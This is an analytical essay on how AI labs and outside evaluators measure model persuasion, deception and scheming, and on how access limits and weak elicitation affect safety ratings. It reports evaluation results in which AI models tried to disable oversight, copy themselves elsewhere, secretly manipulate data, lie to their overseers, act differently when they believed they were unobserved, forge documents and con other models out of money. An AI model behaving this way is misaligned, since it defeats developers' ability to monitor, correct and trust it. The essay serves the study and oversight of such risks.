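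For *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), University of Zurich researchers used this method on the real forum. They posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling its users. For each post, models wrote 16 drafts, an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament, and the researchers published the winner. They then counted real deltas. After they excluded posts that users had deleted, 478 remained.

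| Replies | Share that won a delta | Percentile among users |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 3% | – |
| AI, given only the post | 17% | 98th |
| AI, also given guesses about the poster's age, politics and so on | 18% | 99th |
| AI, fine-tuned on past replies that won deltas | 9% | 88th |

These percentiles rank users by how often their comments win deltas, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's, and reaching the 99th here would not have put a model over OpenAI's threshold. The results still cast some doubt on the rule-out. The replies in the two most successful groups came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, none of them newer than o1, and OpenAI had put GPT-4o in the same 80-to-90 band as o1. With a scaffold, models of about that strength changed minds more often than nearly everyone on the forum, including most of its best debaters.

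The experiment doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed, because every group used 16 drafts and there was no single-draft group. It also doesn't support the complaint about missing fine-tuning, since the fine-tuned replies did about half as well as the others. Those replies came from GPT-4o alone, while the other groups drew on three models, so the difference may not be due to fine-tuning alone. Still, a critic can't assume that training on persuasive examples makes a model more persuasive.

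OpenAI's way of measuring persuasion also seems to have changed. In September it scored GPT-3.5, a much older model, at 50.2 on ChangeMyView. A few months later, Ars Technica reported on OpenAI's figures and put the same model at the 38th percentile. OpenAI may have changed the raters, the human replies or the version of GPT-3.5. The 12-point difference is larger than the gap between o1's score and the 95th percentile.

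OpenAI admits much of this. It says it tries to test the "worst known case", but that its results are "a lower bound for potential risks", because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out behaviour it did not see. It also says that people who talk to a model repeatedly over weeks or months may be affected in ways its tests with human subjects can't capture. This limit matters especially for persuasion. In both of o1's tests with human judges, people read short texts and never talked to the model.

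Because of these limits, OpenAI relies on releasing models step by step and watching how people use them. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes when the company keeps the model's weights, because it can suspend accounts or withdraw the model. But it catches them only after release, and the Medium rating was a condition for releasing the model.

### Mowshowitz's criticism

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), first read the card as a report on the model OpenAI had just released, and did not believe the results. On several tests o1 did worse than o1-preview, the model it replaced, although people who used o1 found it clearly better. In university-level hacking competitions, o1 solved 13% of the challenges, while o1-preview solved 25%. In a set of machine learning contests, with ten attempts at each, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of them, while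 the two versions of o1 did so in 24% and 27%.

Mowshowitz then found an explanation from an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. Roon wrote that the company had run the risk tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Mowshowitz rewrote his post around this, arguing that the card described a substantially weaker model under o1's name and that a company can't show a model is safe to release by testing a different one. He also asked whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a stronger version that was also on sale.

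His second criticism was under-elicitation. o1 scored so low on many of the risk tests that he would not accept the results as a measure even of the earlier checkpoint. He thought o1 might belong at Medium instead of Low for autonomy and hacking, though he would have been surprised to find it at High. He worried more that the same mistakes could one day give a Medium rating to a model that should be rated High.

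He wrote that OpenAI's "lower bound" passage was exactly right, and that it undid the conclusion: "what you need, when determining whether a model is safe, is an upper bound!" This objection applies to persuasion as much as to hacking, because OpenAI meant the passage to cover all its risk tests. Unlike the rest of his criticism, it would still apply if OpenAI had tested the right version.

Mowshowitz noted that the persuasion scores had barely improved. He was more inclined to believe in little progress here than in other areas, since persuasion may not play to o1's strengths, though he added that "we don't know". He did not expect o1 to be dangerously persuasive. He doubted OpenAI's safeguards more than its measurements, because he saw no clear line between political persuasion and ordinary help with making a case. The MakeMePay result gives him some support, since the version of o1 that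 refused to write political messages still played the con artist and got paid 27% of the time.

Mowshowitz also discussed deception, but did not accuse OpenAI of trying too little to elicit it. The card reports that an AI monitor read the reasoning behind about 100,000 answers and flagged 0.17% as deceptive, mostly cases where the model invented a policy or made up a reference. OpenAI was reassured that it found deception only in the service of the user's request. He replied that a model willing to deceive to satisfy a user might equally deceive the user to satisfy whoever wrote its instructions. His reply concerns what the model tends to do. So does OpenAI's test, which measured how often deception turned up in answers to synthetic ChatGPT prompts and gives little evidence of how well o1 could deceive if it tried.

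### OpenAI's replies

Mowshowitz sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December and had received no substantive answer two days later. The closest thing to a reply at the time came from Roon, who said that progress was so fast that the company had to write these cards more often, and that the risk tests were meant more to certify that a model is not dangerous than to show off what it can do.

This explains why OpenAI did not try to improve its scores, but it is a poor defence. Understating a model's abilities in an advertisement mostly harms the company, whereas understating them in a safety test can make a dangerous model look safe. An outdated, weaker version of the model is therefore the wrong one to test.

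OpenAI has a better defence in the original card, which did disclose the substitution, although Mowshowitz treated it as if it had not. In one sentence on the fifteenth page, in the introduction to the risk tests, OpenAI wrote that the model tested as o1 was "a near-final, post-mitigation model" and that the final product's scores might differ. It did not explain what had changed since. The September card was more informative. For that card, OpenAI also tested a near-final version of o1-preview, but it reran some tests on the final version and published both results. Late changes to a model can evidently matter, since o1-preview's success rate on school-level hacking challenges rose from 26.7% to 43.0% and its score on a test of laboratory protocols rose from about 73% to 81%.

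On 19 December OpenAI added a section to the card listing the two checkpoints it had tested. It had run the refusal, jailbreak and similar safety tests on the version released on 5 December, and the risk tests, including persuasion, on "o1-near-final-checkpoint". Changes made after that checkpoint had improved how the model followed formats and instructions. OpenAI called them incremental, noted that the base model was the same, and "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable". It gave no scores from the released model to support this. The section lists no checkpoint for o1 pro. OpenAI added in a footnote that it had already launched an improved o1 on 17 December, which the card does not cover.

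OpenAI's description of the changes is less reassuring than the company intended. In the same card, OpenAI says o1 scored poorly on hacking compared with o1-preview largely because o1-preview was better at following instructions. The late training improved instruction following, the skill that OpenAI says held the tested version back, so there is good reason to rerun the hacking tests.

For persuasion the argument is weaker. Following instructions matters in MakeMeSay, where a careless model loses by saying the codeword, but it probably matters much less in writing one good reply to a Reddit post. An unchanged base model doesn't settle the question either, because the UK's AI Security Institute expects future gains in persuasion to come perhaps more from better post-training than from larger models. GPT-4o may be an example. In September it lost narrowly to the safety-trained o1-preview on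 political messages. By December, after an update that drew on more data about users' preferences, it beat every o1 model that OpenAI compared it with. The late changes to o1 were aimed at following instructions rather than pleasing users, so they probably had a small effect on persuasion. But o1 had the least room on ChangeMyView, and OpenAI could have checked with one more round of ratings.

According to the card, Mowshowitz was also wrong about which version of o1 was used in two sets of tests. The refusal and jailbreak results came from the 5 December release, but he assumed they came from the old checkpoint and hoped that the real o1 had done better. He could not have known which version was used before OpenAI clarified it. METR, the outside tester whose results he found "rather scary", had an earlier checkpoint, as the original card states, but he assumed it had worked with the final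 o1.

The second mistake changes his argument, which attributed much of the difference between METR's strong result and OpenAI's weak ones to the model version. If METR also had an unfinished o1, the difference comes at least partly from the tasks or from the effort METR put into its scaffold. This weakens his complaint about the version and strengthens the one about under-elicitation. But METR tested autonomous work, and a better scaffold may help less with persuasion.

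The clarification conflicts with the card's own description of the deception monitor. OpenAI lists its tests of the model's reasoning among those it ran on the 5 December release, but the description, which is the same in both versions of the card, says the monitor read answers from o1-preview. The 0.17% that OpenAI gives as o1's rate of deceptive answers therefore seems to belong to the previous model. Such confusion began in September, when Sherwood News' *But how risky are OpenAI's new models, really?* reported o1-preview's MakeMePay scores as those of "o1".

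Mowshowitz was right that OpenAI rated o1's persuasion without testing the model it released, and that a lower bound on a model's abilities can't rule out dangerous ones without some estimate of what better elicitation would add. He did not show, or try to show, that the Medium rating for persuasion was wrong. The political test and his own guess both suggest it was correct. The ChangeMyView result is weaker support for the rating, because a modest gain would have brought the score to the only threshold OpenAI had published.

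OpenAI (2025) changed some of its practice in a later card, for the smaller model o3-mini, naming the checkpoints from the start and running most of its risk tests on the version it launched. The exceptions were outside testing by experts and the two persuasion tests that need human judges. It again ran these on a near-final checkpoint and again said the results were still valid. Human ratings take longer to collect than automated scores, which may be why OpenAI didn't run those persuasion tests on the launched version. OpenAI also strengthened its "lower bound" passage. In December it had written that more elicitation "could" bring out behaviour beyond what it observed, and by the end of January it wrote that this was "likely".

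## Apollo Research and METR: outside tests run with limited access

OpenAI also reports tests by two outside groups in the o1 card. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested o1 for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the model's developers or users do not share. METR measured how well o1 could carry out long computer tasks on its own. Neither group tested persuasion, and only Apollo's work is directly about deception.

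### Apollo's test of o1

Apollo gave o1 a goal, a task and access to a computer's command line, then let it discover that its developer or user wanted something else. OpenAI describes the procedure roughly like this:

1. The developer's instructions tell the model to pursue a particular goal strongly.
2. The model starts on a task, such as processing some data.
3. While working, it finds unambiguous evidence that its goal conflicts with what the developer or user wants.
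4. It can switch to the intended goal, pursue its own goal openly, or pursue it in secret. Only secret pursuit counts as scheming.
5. If the model schemed, Apollo interviews it about what it did.

Apollo also ran a version in which it gave o1 a goal without telling the model to pursue it strongly.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1, goal not stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to disable oversight | 0% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
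| Tried to copy itself elsewhere | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Secretly manipulated data | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |
| Lied about the data when asked | – | 71% | 99% | 95% |

Apollo built the scenarios so that scheming would be the best way to reach the goal, so the rates don't predict how often o1 deceives ordinary users. They do show that o1 was capable of basic scheming. In 37% of scenarios, o1 followed its developers' goals when it believed it was being evaluated and switched to its own when it believed there was little oversight.

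o1 manipulated data less often than o1-preview but lied about it more consistently. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of runs in which a model did both:

o1: 0.19 × 0.99 ≈ 0.19
o1-preview: 0.26 × 0.71 ≈ 0.18

The two models were about equal on that measure. A reader would have thought o1 more trustworthy than the other model from the manipulation rates alone, but much less trustworthy from the denials alone.

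OpenAI did not let Apollo read o1's hidden reasoning, so Apollo prompted the model for short summaries of its thinking. These are a weak substitute because o1 lied in nearly every follow-up interview. In 81% of the runs testing for data manipulation, o1 did not manipulate anything. Without the reasoning, it is hard to tell whether it missed the opportunity, saw it and declined, or suspected a test. Apollo later made a superficial check for models that recognised a test and acted on it, and found this in less than 1% of cases. However, Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) notes that the check was harder for OpenAI's reasoning models because their reasoning was not public.

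Apollo relied mainly on the strongly worded goal for elicitation, and OpenAI describes no fine-tuning. Leaving out fine-tuning is defensible, since it can teach a model to scheme. It matters more that OpenAI doesn't identify the version Apollo tested. Outside testers received various snapshots between October and early December 2024, at different stages of training and safety work, so honesty training may have made o1 less inclined to scheme.

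Apollo had expected the strongly worded goal to override any such reluctance, so that the test would measure capability. By June 2025 it no longer thought the rates could be treated as a measure of capability. Apollo wrote that a model that schemes at all must be capable of basic scheming, but one that schemes in 70% of runs isn't necessarily better at it than one that schemes in 30%, because the models may differ only in how inclined they are to scheme. A rate of 5% is therefore a poor guide to the most o1 could do.

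### Whether Apollo's opinion could support a rule-out

Apollo thought o1's scheming was unlikely to lead to catastrophe because the model did not seem good enough at acting on its own. OpenAI called this a subjective belief and added that Apollo's evaluations "were not designed to directly assess this risk".

OpenAI did not formally base a rating on that opinion. Its framework at the time had no category for deception, and OpenAI rated o1 Low for autonomy after running its own tests. OpenAI also applied its warning about lower bounds to tests by its "third-party partners". But Apollo's opinion is the most reassuring statement about scheming in the system card, and a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a test result.

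Apollo's judgment about o1 was not enough to rule out great harm from scheming. Apollo had already found that the model could scheme, so a developer would have to show that it could not do great harm that way. That requires an upper limit on how well the model can act alone over many steps, which Apollo's scenarios did not provide. An informed guess from specialists is worth publishing, and this one may well have been right, but it gives no margin to compare with a threshold.

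OpenAI gave a similar reassurance, on different grounds, in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o. It reported that Apollo had tested whether GPT-4o could reason about itself and about other people's beliefs, and thought the model unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Apollo thought GPT-4o lacked skills that scheming requires. By December, it thought o1 had enough skill for simple scheming but was too weak an agent to do much damage with it. GPT-4o never schemed in the three later tests in the table above, which gives some support to Apollo's judgement of that model, though Apollo again relied on prompting.

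The outside tests of GPT-4o also came too late to affect its first release. OpenAI brought in METR and Apollo after it had released the text version, according to a passage reproduced in the online post *GPT-4o system card*. The post also reviews OpenAI's own tests of the model and, on persuasion, calls it "unclear whether substantially more powerful scaffolding/prompting is possible". This directly raises the question of elicitation in a persuasion test, months before the argument over o1, but does not accuse OpenAI of doing too little.

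### METR's test of o1

METR's results bear on whether o1 was too weak an agent to be dangerous. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 on varied, multi-step computer tasks. With a simple scaffold, o1 appeared to do worse than a publicly available model. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, for instance by having o1 choose among six options at each step. With those changes, o1 did about as well as people given two hours per attempt, and better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, which ran on the simple scaffold. The comparison with Claude favours o1 because METR had not tailored Claude's scaffold in the same way.

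METR did not consider even the better result a good upper bound. The first attempts at tailoring the scaffold had already raised the score a lot, so more work would probably have raised it further. METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including cases where o1 failed to use its tools correctly. OpenAI had not told METR which tool-use formats it had trained the model on. o1 also reasoned impressively in places, solving one task that METR had never seen a public model solve.

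A made-up example shows how much the spurious failures could matter. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of runs and 70% of its failures are spurious. If the tester counts every spurious failure as a success, as METR's guidelines allow when the tester cannot fix the problem, the score becomes

0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.82

That overstates the score if some of those runs would have failed later for a genuine reason. If only a third of them succeeded after repairs, the score would be 54%. The corrected score could therefore fall anywhere in a wide range, and a developer with a threshold of 60% could not tell whether the model was above or below it.

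METR tested o1's autonomy and did not directly measure how well it deceives, but clumsiness with tools could also hide deception in tests where a model has to deceive by acting. Apollo's scenarios also ran at a command line, so a model that decided to tamper with something but got the command wrong could look like one that never tried. OpenAI's summary gives no count of such failures. Clumsiness with tools would affect the follow-up interviews much less, since o1 only had to talk in them. It lied in almost all of them.

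METR is right about what its result can support, and OpenAI published METR's reasons in the system card without disputing them. OpenAI could easily have removed one of the problems by telling METR how it had trained o1 to use tools. A company that withholds such information from an outside tester can't treat a low score as strong evidence that the model is weak.

### Claude Opus 4: a snapshot that looked worse than the product

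In 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 to test before the model's release in May. Apollo told Anthropic that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm by scheming. But Apollo also said that in situations where deception was useful, the snapshot "schemes and deceives at such high rates that we advise against deploying this model", even inside the company.

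Apollo gave several reasons for this. The snapshot schemed far more than any model Apollo had tested before when told to pursue a goal strongly, and it still schemed at least occasionally on almost every test when given the goal without that emphasis. Its schemes were also more elaborate, and in one run it forged legal documents, though Apollo thought none of its attempts would have worked in practice.

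Anthropic released a later version of the model, and afterwards allowed Apollo to publish a comparison of the two. Apollo pooled the results of seven tests:

- Without strong instructions, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.
- With strong instructions, the overall rate did not change significantly. The released model improved on four tests and got worse on three.

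Tests of the snapshot therefore overstated how readily the released model would scheme unprompted. The rates under strong instructions don't suggest that the released model had become less able to scheme, though Apollo no longer treats those rates as a clean measure of ability. Later training seems to have changed the model's inclinations more than its abilities, as one would expect if Anthropic had mainly trained it to behave better. The released Opus 4 still schemed more often without strong instructions than any of the Sonnet models in the comparison.

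Apollo advised against releasing an earlier version of the model, and its warning came early enough for Anthropic to train the model further. A buyer who took the warning as a verdict on the released model would therefore have been misled, and the case does not prove that Anthropic released a model against outside advice. Apollo described its advice as a precaution pending "further investigation and safety training" only in its later account.

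Apollo remained unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the snapshot, what safety level Anthropic had assigned it, or which safeguards would be in place after release. In hindsight, it would have worded the warning more narrowly, saying that everyday users were likely to encounter some deception and that Anthropic should find out why and do more safety training before deploying the model. Limited access thus made it hard for Apollo to justify an alarming conclusion about the snapshot, as it had with a reassuring conclusion about o1.

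### What outside testers can see in 2026

Some of these gaps have narrowed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, which makes it possible to measure the effect of late training. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for a pilot study described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In July, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page listed an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage that compared the model with pre-release checkpoints.

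Outside testers had meanwhile begun to argue that testing the finished model was not enough. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that a test just before release does nothing to prevent harm during that time. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, an article in Apollo's research series, argues that testing the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess scheming. It says outsiders should also examine intermediate checkpoints, the rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. The comparison of the two versions of Opus 4 supports this argument, because neither version alone would have shown in which direction training had changed the model.

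In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", much more than it had given Apollo. Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish.

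OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo, METR and two other research groups, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's part is the most relevant to deception. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers. They will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

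- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' aims.
- Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. It can choose its own priorities and elicitation experiments within the agreed access. Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are.

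Critics replied that this was less than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September, when he too spoke of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made a similar complaint and noted that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance.

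OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. A choice of training checkpoints and months of work on site are a large improvement on the access Apollo had for o1, though the critics are right that this is not employee-like access. Most of their complaints concern oversight of the company more than the quality of a deception test.

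### Who controls what gets published

Outsiders benefit from a better test only if they can learn the results. As of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

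Under the terms announced ten days later, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly challenge without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR's October review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment fell under an earlier arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's report, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing.

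At OpenAI, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect readers' ability to judge its conclusions. It can't publish anything it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

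Redactions can be extensive even when the evaluator is free to state its conclusion. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. That assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, where details of methods are valuable to competitors, so a deception test might need fewer redactions. But if a company removed the scores, the number of attempts or the model version from a report on deception, readers would again have to take the evaluator's word that the elicitation was good enough.

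### Fine-tuning and helpful-only models

In describing access for Apollo, METR and Transluce, OpenAI mentions checkpoints, training data, tools and computing power, but not a right to fine-tune models or a guarantee of helpful-only versions. OpenAI doesn't say whether the "compute needed to conduct independent testing" covers any fine-tuning, or whether the checkpoints include one from before safety training, which might serve much the same purpose as a helpful-only model.

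Anthropic's arrangement is more promising on this point. Anthropic had already promised to test models without safety training, so METR staff with the same access as its risk teams can probably use such models too. It is less clear whether they may also train a model for a particular test.

For persuasion, an explicit right to do both would let an outsider check directly whether a company's score was too low. For deception, access to helpful-only models matters more. One of the four claims Apollo must assess at OpenAI is that "strong evaluations and red teaming" do not bring out subversion, and it can confirm this only if it has the means to run a strong evaluation.

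## OpenAI's deep research card and the promise to test fine-tuned models

OpenAI's deep research is a version of its o3 model that searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. In its *Deep Research System Card* (25 February 2025), OpenAI rated the model Medium for persuasion, the same as o1. OpenAI tested the version it had launched, so the complaint about outdated snapshots doesn't apply here. But it justified the rating partly by arguing that the model is slow and expensive. It also described the persuasion scores as the most that elicitation could bring out, and elsewhere as a lower bound.

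In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, including persuasion. It reported no such persuasion test for deep research. Seven weeks after publishing the deep research card, it scaled back the promise and removed persuasion from the risks that could block a release.

### Slow and expensive, therefore Medium

OpenAI conceded that deep research "writes impressive structured arguments", but thought it was a poor tool for mass persuasion because it uses a lot of computing power, answers slowly and has low usage limits. It argued that propagandists would probably prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model.

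That is a sensible guess about propagandists, but it doesn't show that deep research is unable to persuade at a High level. The first version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), defined the levels by how persuasive a model's output is:

- **Low:** about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** about as persuasive as typical human writing or conversation, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper.
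- **High:** about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent".
- **Critical:** persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that goes against their natural interest.

Cost is part of the reasoning behind these levels. OpenAI worried that strong persuasion, which normally takes a lot of human effort, would become almost free, so an expensive model is less dangerous than a cheap one with the same skill. But the definition of High doesn't mention price or speed, and an attacker could get around both by having deep research write one excellent argument and a cheap model reword it ten thousand times. A swindler with one rich victim doesn't need scale. The usage limits are OpenAI's own safeguard, and they would not bind anyone who stole the model.

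On ChangeMyView, deep research scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles, like OpenAI's other models, and below the 95th percentile that OpenAI treats as far better than humans. The persuasion tests no longer included the comparison of political messages that OpenAI had used for o1. They also did not measure repeated exposure or emotional reliance. OpenAI wrote that it was rethinking its approach to persuasion because the influence operations it detects often involve one or the other.

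### A good con artist that lost the word game

The other two tests were MakeMePay, in which the model plays a con artist, and MakeMeSay, in which it must trick GPT-4o into saying a secret codeword. Two days later OpenAI (2025) published a card for GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, with results for these two tests.

| Test | o1 (safety-trained) | o3-mini | Deep research | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
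| MakeMePay, conversations with a payment | 27% | – | 36% | 57% |
| MakeMePay, share of the money | 4% | – | 21% | below 21% |
| MakeMeSay, games won | – | 62% | 24% | 72% |

Deep research did worse at MakeMeSay than GPT-4o, an older model, and far worse than the small o3-mini. Chance is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI ran 32 games per codeword, and even if it had used only one codeword, the standard error of the gap between deep research and o3-mini would be

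√(0.24 × 0.76 / 32 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 32) ≈ 0.11

The gap is 0.38, more than three times as large.

One explanation is specialisation. OpenAI trained deep research to search, read and write comprehensive reports, and graded its answers against reference answers or detailed marking guides. A habit of writing at length could hurt it in MakeMeSay, because longer messages are more likely to include the codeword or make GPT-4o suspicious.

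But deep research took a larger share of the money in MakeMePay than any other model in OpenAI's comparison, so it was not bad at manipulation in general. Combining the figures from the two cards gives about $58 per payment for deep research, roughly $15 for o1 and less than $37 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 got paid more often because its strategy was to ask for two or three dollars at a time. A criminal would care more about the total, and by that measure deep research did better.

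A breakdown of the lost games would help explain the MakeMeSay score. A model can fail by saying the codeword itself, by never getting GPT-4o to say it, or by being so obvious that GPT-4o guesses it. OpenAI gives only the share of wins. If many failures were of the first kind, a simple scaffold could block any message containing the codeword and ask for another. Suppose deep research then won those games as often as it won the rest. To match o3-mini, it would have to have blurted out the word in about 61 of every 100 games:

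24 / (100 − 61) ≈ 0.62

That would be about 80% of its failures, so this fix alone probably wouldn't close the gap. Better prompts, such as ones that tell the model to write short, casual messages, might do more.

Specialisation probably explains most of the low score, but it doesn't rule out under-elicitation. A model with a habit that hurts it in a particular game needs more elicitation than usual. OpenAI adjusted the helpful-only version's settings and tools by hand to raise its scores on hacking and software tests, but it describes no comparable effort for persuasion. It also switched off browsing in both games because they require no outside information. That is reasonable for a word game, but a real con artist might well look up the target first. The 24% is therefore a fair guide to what a casual user would get from the product in such a game, but not to the most the model could do.

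GPT-4.5 also received a Medium rating for persuasion, although it won three times as many word games. OpenAI labels both games "contextual", and it had explained for o1 that contextual tests don't affect risk ratings. The games are the only persuasion tests for which OpenAI published GPT-4.5's results, so if the same rule applied, none of the published tests counted towards the rating.

GPT-4.5 did best on MakeMeSay, which OpenAI describes as a measure of "deception capabilities", but did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of OpenAI's other risk tests. A developer therefore can't infer from weak results in hacking or AI research that a model is unpersuasive. Skill at deception also doesn't imply a strong inclination to deceive. In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-4.5 took no scheming actions in three of six evaluations, while o1 had schemed in all six.

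### Maximum elicitation and a lower bound

OpenAI reported persuasion scores only for the safety-trained version of deep research. For each of the three tests, it said that the model does not refuse the task, so the production models "represent the maximum capability elicitation".

The conclusion doesn't follow. If a model never refuses, the tester has excluded one reason for a low score. The model may still have had a mediocre prompt, too few attempts, a thin scaffold or no training for the task. OpenAI's hacking tests credited a model with solving a challenge if it succeeded in any of 12 attempts. Counting MakeMeSay the same way, and treating the attempts as independent, would turn 24% into

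1 − 0.76¹² ≈ 0.96

That measure would exaggerate the danger to any one person, who would grow wary after a few failed tricks. It is fairer for a scammer who contacts twelve strangers and needs to fool only one.

OpenAI may have meant only that the production model was the stronger of its two versions. It still needed to check this, because o1-preview's scores had shown that which version is stronger depends on the test. OpenAI wrote in its description of MakeMePay that safety measures "may reduce models' capacity for manipulation". But on a set of practical computer tasks, the safety-trained GPT-4.5 scored 40% and the helpful-only version 25%.

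OpenAI also contradicted the claim of maximum elicitation almost immediately. After describing the MakeMeSay results, it wrote that they were probably lower bounds because better elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance". The lower-bound statement is more credible because it fits the testing that OpenAI describes.

In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI still noted that the model doesn't refuse to play MakeMeSay, and it kept the warning about lower bounds. It dropped the claim about maximum elicitation from its descriptions of both games. This improved the wording, but OpenAI still gave no helpful-only score for MakeMeSay.

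### The 2023 promise

OpenAI had set itself a much higher standard in the 2023 framework. It wanted to assess the "worst known case" for each risk. It would test models with well-tuned prompts, as well as "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. It planned to repeat the tests as often as needed to catch any significant change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled.

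The promise covered persuasion, which was one of the four risks the framework tracked. It also covered deception, because OpenAI said it counted tests of deception and social engineering as part of the persuasion category. A critic who says a persuasion test from this period should have included task-specific fine-tuning is therefore holding OpenAI to its own promise.

OpenAI's deep research card repeats the phrase "worst known case" and lists custom training among the company's general methods. But it reports no persuasion tests of a helpful-only version or a version fine-tuned to persuade. OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them, but the card contains no evidence that the company kept its promise to test fine-tuned models for persuasion.

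The 2023 framework also included a scorecard, marked as illustrative and with placeholder results, that suggests what tests OpenAI was considering. In one, a digital "friend" would talk politics with someone over a long period. Others would try to trick employees into giving away their passwords, persuade them to copy the company's model to a new location, or get a biology lab to approve subtly dangerous research proposals. These tests were not commitments, but they would have measured whether real people acted on what a model told them, which none of the tests OpenAI reported for deep research did.

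There were reasonable arguments against fine-tuning. The easiest approach would have been to reward a model each time GPT-4o paid it in MakeMePay, but the model might have learned tricks that work only on GPT-4o. Training on human conversations would be more relevant, though it doesn't always help. In the University of Zurich experiment on Reddit, the fine-tuned replies changed fewer minds than the others. OpenAI made neither argument in the card. The risk of learning tricks specific to GPT-4o is a reason to test the trained model on people, which OpenAI could have done on a small scale.

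### Adler's complaint

Steven Adler helped lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, as he explained in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In 2025, after leaving the company, he argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that developers underestimate their models' dangers when they don't train versions specifically to show how far someone could develop a dangerous ability.

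Adler wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models. He called its vision "truly laudable and great", but public reports did not make clear that the company was following through. He thought all the leading companies should do this testing, and that those not yet willing or able could make smaller improvements in the meantime. His example was the design of new biological weapons, but his argument also applies to persuasion, since OpenAI's promise covered both.

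Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), a separate comparison of seven companies, supports him. None of the seven had reported fine-tuning a model for a particular task or subject, and three of them, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, had reported no dangerous-capability tests. The OpenAI entry draws on the company's card for o3 and o4-mini, which came out the day after OpenAI changed its policy, so it can't show that OpenAI broke the 2023 promise.

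A commenter named Daniel, who had been on a team that helped start this kind of testing in 2022, was "surprised and sad" that task-specific fine-tuning was still not the norm. He recalled warning at the time that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. He wrote that everyone had agreed and said they would get to it eventually, which suggests that people in the field had seen prompting alone as a temporary measure.

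Another commenter argued that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when a company releases it, because outsiders later build better scaffolds and fine-tune it. Adler mostly agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have their own specialised versions, which may well be stronger in their area, and don't seem to test those either.

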